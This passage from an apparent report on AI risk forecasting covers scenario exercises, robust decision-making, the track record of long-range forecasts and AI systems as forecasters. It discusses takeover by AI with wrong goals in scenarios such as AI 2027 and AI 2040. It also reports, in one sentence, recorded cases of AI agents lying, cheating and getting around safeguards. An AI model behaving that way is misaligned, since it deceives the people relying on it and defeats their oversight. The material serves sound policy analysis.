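Some of the failure to find strong cruxes was unavoidable. The questions for 2030 covered only the first seven of the 77 years until 2100. Someone who is already confident also can't expect their estimate to change much. If a sceptic's estimate is 0.1%, the average of the estimates they might hold in 2030, weighted by probability, must also be 0.1%, so the chance that it will reach 1% is at most 10%. No one forecast what they would believe if several surprising things happened together, which could change their estimate much more than any one alone. In a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues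 interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to find better questions, and produced 75.

A smaller gap between forecasts might not change what governments should do. One sceptic argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. That seems right for precautions with minor drawbacks, which would be worthwhile at either figure. But a 25-fold difference in risk could determine whether a measure with major drawbacks, such as a long halt to AI development, is worthwhile.

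## Scenario exercises and planning without agreed probabilities

Governments must make decisions about AI even though forecasters still disagree after months of debate. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation needs an agreed causal model and agreed probabilities, and under deep uncertainty at least one of these is missing. Planners can instead write several detailed scenarios and ask how a policy would fare in each. Robust decision-making uses computer models to run a similar test across many more possible futures.

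### How planners build a set of scenarios

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to choose scenarios. Planners list the uncertain factors, give each a few possible values and consider every combination. They discard combinations that make no sense, then group the rest until a handful of clearly different futures remain.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this method to write five scenarios about advanced AI, each with two endings, for *The future of AI* (2025). CFG began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because backlash matters mainly through its effects on other factors, and job losses because they mostly follow from what AI can do. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. For instance, AI research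 counts as automated if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times faster.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could rule out. For example, it ruled out an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not become a high enough national security priority without that automation. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. The four exclusions that CFG describes would together leave 210, which the team reduced to ten storylines by judging which were similar or important.

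Some of the exclusions are debatable. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less relevant to policy, not because it considered them unlikely. Bad outcomes are therefore overrepresented in the set, and the share of bad endings doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is. CFG also ruled out any developer having a lead of a year or more when the best American developer is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement. Read literally, this excludes every future without an agreement in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead.

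The five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI research accelerates and whether one developer dominates. In Plateau, progress slows and the leading company bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people have time to adapt to AI that is useful but limited. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

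### What different scenario sets vary

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a 2023 set made with a similar method. For the original set, the office gave five uncertainties two extreme values each, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new set, the office scored six uncertainties from 1 to 5: AI capability, access to AI models, security, adoption, effects on jobs and global cooperation. It left out any UK government response so that officials can test different policies against the same background.

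The outcomes of these scenarios depend on more than capability. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score, but security measures contain most harms in Slow Burn and do so only with difficulty in Open Frontier, where powerful models are widely available.

Even the lowest score describes AI that is much more capable than the systems of 2026. The Government Office for Science's finding that capabilities will keep increasing holds across its five scenarios partly because the office built continued progress into all of them. The scenarios also generally assume that people will use AI more widely as it becomes more capable, though the office acknowledges that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this. Many economists expect slow adoption to limit growth even if AI improves rapidly. The scenarios leave out this possibility, which matters to one of the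 main disagreements about AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, a single story with two endings. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on feedback from more than 100 people. They later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises, but Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. AI takes over AI research in 2027 in both endings, so readers cannot use them to compare fast progress with slow progress.

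The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its main story, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by tracking AI chips and inspecting each other's data centres. Shorter branches follow other American choices in 2029, such as racing ahead or sabotaging China's AI programme. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries have to behave believably.

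| Scenario set | What varies | What stays fixed | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Pace of AI research, concentration of developers | No year-long Chinese lead without an agreement | 2029 to 2032, depending on the ending |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs, cooperation | Some further AI progress, no new UK policy | 2030, with brief notes to 2040 |
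| *AI 2027* | Whether developers slow down | AI automates AI research in 2027 | About 2030 |
| *AI 2040* | America's response in 2029 | Superintelligence by about 2030 if nobody intervenes | 2040 |

None of the main stories goes beyond 2040, so they can show how humans or AI systems might gain control, but not whether either would keep it for centuries or whether competition would slowly produce an evolutionary future. Plan A ends with people handing so much over to AI systems that they could no longer shut all the systems down. This could still be a human-controlled future by Assadi's definition, because people chose the systems' values.

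### What a scenario can establish

Writing a detailed story tests whether a path is coherent. The business writer Ryuta Hamamoto reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) that the AI Futures Project calls this test "scenario scrutiny". Its researchers argue that most AI policy proposals fail the test when someone tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which they succeed.

The test can also show what a plan depends on. According to *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. A government could use the remaining 1.5% for a secret project, which the AI Futures Project calculates would take more than a decade to produce an AI system that gave it a decisive advantage. Plan A takes about a decade, so if a secret project needed only six years, the plan could fail even if everything else went as intended.

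Readers can also find hidden causal assumptions. CFG's first draft assumed that a state-backed AI race would lead to open conflict. Some expert reviewers thought that rival powers might instead settle into a long stand-off, so CFG wrote an ending for each possibility.

A story can also show how a policy would fail. In the Plateau ending with the hacking wave, the company releases its model and relies on safeguards to stop people from retraining it for crime. Researchers break the safeguards, nobody can recall the copies, and governments ban such releases only after the damage is done. Anyone who favours relying on such safeguards has to explain what would happen if they failed, however probable the story is.

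A set of coherent scenarios does not show how likely any of them is, however many it includes. CFG and the UK government both declined to give likelihoods, and being one of five scenarios does not give a scenario a 20% chance. Evidence about likelihood has to come from outside the scenarios. For example, progress in the Plateau scenario has levelled off by late 2026, but METR found that progress at Anthropic was accelerating that autumn.

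Tabletop exercises also don't show how likely an outcome is. Girven reports that a team at RAND ran 52 sessions based on nine AGI-related crises, to prepare decision-makers rather than predict events. Such sessions can show that officials lack a plan or the information they need. But if players chose to shut down an AI system in half the sessions, that would not mean real leaders had a 50% chance of doing so.

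### Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

Adding details to a story often makes it seem more probable, even though it can only make the story less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, even though the second question required an additional event. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

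Long AI scenarios may have a similar effect. Even if a scenario is very unlikely to be right in every detail, its ending may still be likely, because many other scenarios could end the same way. Readers should therefore estimate the probability of the ending separately from that of the whole scenario.

Detail is still useful because it lets people check later what the authors got wrong, but it is riskier in a recommendation. Hamamoto reports that five *AI 2040* authors gave Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, but a reader of a year-by-year account could easily think it more likely. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expresses regret for blurring the line between description and recommendation, and calls the problem an inherent difficulty of the format.

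### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems where a few scenarios are not enough. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends starting with the policies and looking for the conditions under which each would fail. Planners usually start by estimating what the future will be like, then choose the best policy for it.

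Analysts choose several policies and a measure of success. They run each policy through computer models hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and use statistical methods to find what the failures have in common. For example, a water plan might fail whenever rainfall drops by more than 10% and the population grows quickly. The analysts then revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computation is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

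This can make a disagreement much smaller. People who will never agree on a full set of probabilities for rainfall may still agree that a 10% drop is plausible enough to prepare for.

One way to compare policies is by regret, which measures how much worse a policy does than the best available alternative:

Regret = best result any policy achieves under a model − result of the chosen policy under that model

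The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes its use in climate policy and agricultural research planning. The paper contrasts minimax regret with max-min, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case result and is often too conservative.

### An illustrative example with three policies

The table applies these rules to control of the far future, using invented scores. Each column assumes the world is heading for a particular outcome unless somebody intervenes. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the long-run future goes under each policy, with regret in brackets.

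| Policy | Human-controlled | AI-controlled | Evolutionary | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI as fast as possible | 90 (0) | 10 (45) | 30 (30) | 10 | 45 |
| Require safety tests in one country | 80 (10) | 50 (5) | 35 (25) | 35 | 25 |
| Agree binding international limits | 45 (45) | 55 (0) | 60 (0) | 45 | 45 |

The max-min rule favors international limits because their worst score, 45, is the highest worst score of any option. Minimax regret favors safety tests because international limits would score far below the best option if humans were going to keep control anyway.

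Planners who prefer to compare average scores may not need precise probabilities either. Suppose they agree on a 20% chance that the world is heading for AI control. Safety tests then have a higher average score than international limits if the chance that it is heading for human control is above 35%. A planner who puts that chance at 50% and another who puts it at 70% can both support safety tests.

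Safety tests are weakest in the evolutionary column, because tests in one country do little about competition between countries. An analyst could add preparations for an international agreement, to be used only if competition gets out of control. If these preparations lowered every other score by three points but raised the evolutionary score to 50, the largest regret would fall from 25 to 13. But if the warning came too late for an agreement, the evolutionary score would also drop by three points, to 32, and the largest regret would be 28, slightly worse than with no preparations.

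Oddly, adding a policy that minimax regret would never select can change which policy it does select. Suppose someone proposes a policy that scores 100 in the evolutionary column and zero in the others. Its largest regret is 90, so the rule would never select it. But its score of 100 raises the largest regret of safety tests to 65, while that of international limits stays at 45, so the rule now selects international limits.

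### Applications to AI

Work on AI has so far mostly argued for robust decision-making rather than applied it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends testing AI policies across hundreds of plausible futures. It argues that relying on contested forecasts leads either to gridlock, because people cannot agree on the assumptions, or to plans that fail when the forecast is wrong. *Rebooting AI Governance* also proposes using methods for deep uncertainty.

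A supplement to *AI 2040* compares several policies, but it relies on one person's judgement. According to Hamamoto, Eli Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. The estimates were 72% for Plan A, 50% for sabotaging China's programme, 40% if the leading company used some of its lead to work on safety, and 25% for a race. Lifland had little confidence in the exact numbers but was confident that Plan A was substantially better than the others.

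A robust analysis would test that ranking under different causal models, including ones in which China cheats or in which giving AI systems the right goals is easy. If it were easy, a race would carry much less risk of AI takeover, and the case for Plan A would depend more on other dangers, such as a few people gaining too much power.

Analysts would also need models that can represent the three control outcomes, and economic models such as *GATE* cannot. They could build a model of governments, companies and AI systems competing for power, but its equations would be largely guesswork. Running it thousands of times would explore only the possibilities its designers had included.

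### RAND's advice and its main weakness

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around a single date for AGI. Military planners already prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues would prioritize investments useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They also recommend that governments say when a policy makes sense only on a particular timeline, and reconsider it as evidence comes in.

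Sarma and colleagues also recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before it is on sale, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but the government must build the delivery systems years in advance. Events such as an AI system completing a software project that takes several weeks should prompt a review. They warn against making the response automatic, because it is hard to know in advance what a milestone will mean.

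Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Badly designed rules could favour large companies over small ones and slow down useful research. Sarma and colleagues add that a planner could justify almost any precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

The main objection to this approach is that a policy that does tolerably well in every scenario may do too little in those with the highest stakes. Sarma and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029 and that, if they are right, many of the recommended preparations would not be ready in time. They recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done fastest. This helps, but it does not make a modest policy strong enough for the highest-stakes scenarios.

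The objection is most serious for robust satisficing, which is choosing a policy that is good enough under as many models as possible. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines this rule as a guide to long-term policy. In the illustrative table, a planner who accepts any score of at least 35 would be satisfied with safety tests, which reach that level in every column. The rule gives no weight to the 25 points that international limits would add in the evolutionary column, however much those points are worth.

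Minimax regret accounts for the stakes if the scores reflect them. If each point in the evolutionary column were worth ten points elsewhere, the largest regret for safety tests would be 250, and international limits would become the minimax regret choice. But the rule doesn't use probabilities, so a far-fetched model with enormous stakes could determine the decision. Planners therefore still have to judge which models are plausible enough to include.

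Governments can sometimes avoid choosing between modest and drastic policies by preparing for a drastic one without committing to it. Alexander reports that the technology to monitor data centres under Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. A government could develop this technology now and decide later whether to seek an agreement, but it would have to start before being sure that the agreement was necessary.

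## The track record of long-range forecasts

Planners could give more weight to a causal model if the people who hold it have forecast well in the past. To check this, planners need precisely recorded forecasts that are old enough for the outcome to be clear. Very few forecasts over 25 years meet both conditions.

### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, the last of which ran until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and to carry out a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters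 were specialists on the topic, and the rest were highly educated generalists.

The researchers used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The table compares average scores with those of a simple base-rate forecast, which gives every country the same probability. That probability was the actual frequency of the event, which nobody could have known in advance, so the comparison favours the base rate.

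| Question | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists beat the base rate on both topics, except for a tie on nuclear weapons at five years. They beat generalists only on nuclear weapons. For the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72% and generalists 52%. For the other countries, the averages were 9% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a discussion of the same data, adds that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew with the length of the forecast.

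Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped more in forecasting nuclear weapons than borders because the engineering of building a bomb is much better understood than the politics of borders. Forecasts about control of the far future depend on both kinds of knowledge. How much computing power an AI system needs is partly an engineering question, but whether rival states will keep a treaty is much more like a question about borders.

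The study was small, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The results therefore show that some 25-year forecasts can be skilful, but not that most are.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The forecasters disagreed about the causal mechanism, and those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities than those who thought it was robust. Those who thought it was robust have scored better so far because there has been no nuclear war. But if the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would still have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The absence of nuclear war over those years therefore favours a model with almost no risk over one with a 5% annual risk by less than four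 to one.

Specialists on nuclear weapons also scored better than generalists on nuclear war over the first 25 years. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, because they had given it a lower probability. For the full century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same average forecast, 40% and 42%, so knowing who did better up to 2022 doesn't help in choosing between the century forecasts.

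### Forecasts that are hard to grade

Technology forecasts have a longer history, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to judge, and few forecasters said how confident they were. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for example if a government agency stops collecting the relevant data.

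The wording of a forecast matters. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but had not declared itself a nuclear power, so a 1988 forecast that it would "get the bomb" could already have been true. Tetlock's question required a declaration, which India made with its 1998 tests. When his team regraded India as a nuclear power from the start, the five-year scores did not change, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on how India is classified.

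Recent AI forecasts have similar problems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this had not happened at Anthropic and would probably take nine to 15 months. But the prediction might have been correct if "code" included scripts that AI systems write and run only once. A forecast that humans will still control the world in 2200 would be much harder to grade.

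### Forecasters underestimated AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the results AI later achieved. The benchmarks in the first three rows test competition mathematics, academic knowledge and understanding of long texts.

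| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

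Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, where they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters were also closer on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, although both groups' forecasts were more than 30 times too high. Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did, which helped them on these questions and hurt them on AI, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The typical member of each group was no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

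Forecasts made later were also often too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

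The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

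Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or the older one would return. His forecasts were often about halfway between the two. Averaging is a reasonable response to uncertainty about which trend will hold, but it can produce a forecast that matches neither.

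Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them test the same trend, so his examples are not independent. There are also exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts of benchmark scores in a one-year survey were mostly close to the actual scores.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate a forecast's error. In a survey that ended in December 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But one reader pointed out that this score meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

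Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than many people expected. Even *AI 2027*, whose scenario was unusually fast, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

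### From capabilities to the far future

The tournament participants who forecast best over three years did not agree about the next 75. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This was a weak test, partly because most participants were about equally accurate and partly because the accuracy score combined questions about AI with questions about subjects such as hydrogen prices. It would be more informative to check whether the participants who were right about AI in particular were more worried about it.

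Even that would test only part of their causal models. The two sides in the 2023 debate disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI surpassed people at most cognitive work, and benchmark scores provide no evidence about that.

Fast progress can still change a risk estimate by changing how likely each scenario is. The institute's expert panel gave median chances of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. To keep the calculation simple, ignore the scenario in between. Someone who accepts these figures and raises the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should change their overall estimate from

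0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

to

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

A sceptic who gives 0.1% and 0.2% for the same two scenarios would raise their overall estimate only from 0.12% to 0.16%. Both people learned the same thing about the speed of progress, but that gives neither a reason to adopt the other's view of its consequences.

The economic record is slightly more useful for comparing mechanisms. AI capability has risen rapidly with little effect on growth, as economists who believe in weak links or slow adoption would expect. But this is only mild support for their view, because growth can also change little at first in models that end in explosive growth.

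More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would be strong evidence for the experts' view of timing, but it would not show whether humans could control AGI.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that these probabilities are not a sound basis for policy. The track record partly supports their argument. Forecasters have shown skill over 25 years only on events with known precursors, and nobody has shown that skill at short-range forecasting extends to existential risk.

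Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, disagrees with them about the danger but sympathises with their caution. She compares science to a court, whose rules exclude some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use. Such rules make science slow, but they let people who start with different beliefs agree. She thinks that if governments relaxed them, vaccine bans would be more likely to follow than careful AI regulation.

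She worries that AI may not leave enough time. Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. AI research can go out of date in months. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When it tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to work without AI.

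Cotra still thinks scientists could agree in time to justify serious technical standards. There are now many AI agents, and researchers have recorded thousands of cases in which they lied, cheated or got around safeguards. Such evidence also accumulates more quickly when AI progress is faster.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the figure to indicate that several basic debates are unresolved, and does not claim that it is precise. He expects those debates to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and wants a pause in AI development now. In Tom Reed's interview with him, Irving doubts that current evidence will be enough because it all comes from models that are still below human level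 in important respects. A safety method that works on them might fail on their successors.

The disagreement between Cotra and Irving about timing can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe. Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody pauses, and q the chance that clear evidence of the danger would arrive in time to act. Suppose that a pause would always work and would cost C whenever it began, and that the catastrophe would cost L. Pausing now costs C. Waiting for evidence has an expected cost of p × [qC + (1 − q)L]. Pausing now is therefore better if

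C/L < p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The table gives the highest cost at which an immediate pause would be worthwhile, as a share of the cost of the catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | 90% chance of timely evidence | 10% chance of timely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 47% |

If the risk is 5%, becoming pessimistic about the evidence raises the acceptable cost nearly ninefold. A real pause might fail or become harder to arrange later, and either would change the figures.

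Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that this calculation needs a probability they distrust. But a government that waits for better evidence is also judging that the evidence will probably come in time or that the risk is small. If it can't defend a number for either, it could compare policies across a range of values, as in robust decision-making.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI may itself become a source of better forecasts. In July 2026 the institute announced that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts used for comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is reasonable.

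Live contests avoid the problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on standard questions.

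Less is known about how well AI systems make conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on standard questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

Causal forecasts are even harder, because a condition and an outcome may share a cause, as when a war slows both AI and the economy. An AI system could try to separate the condition's effect from that of the shared cause by forecasting every combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which a computer could work through but most people could not.

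The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems can do this well. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times, which nobody can do with history. But the game has fixed rules, so success would not show that a system could work out which rules govern competition between real states.

AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced a solution to one.

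No AI system has a decades-long forecasting record. Testing one on Tetlock's questions from 1988 would not be fair, because its training data would include what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers whether human forecasters are already close to the limit of how predictable world events are. If they are, AI systems will soon stop improving at forecasting and will be little help with long-range disagreements. If AI systems become far better than people, it will still take 25 years to score their 25-year forecasts.
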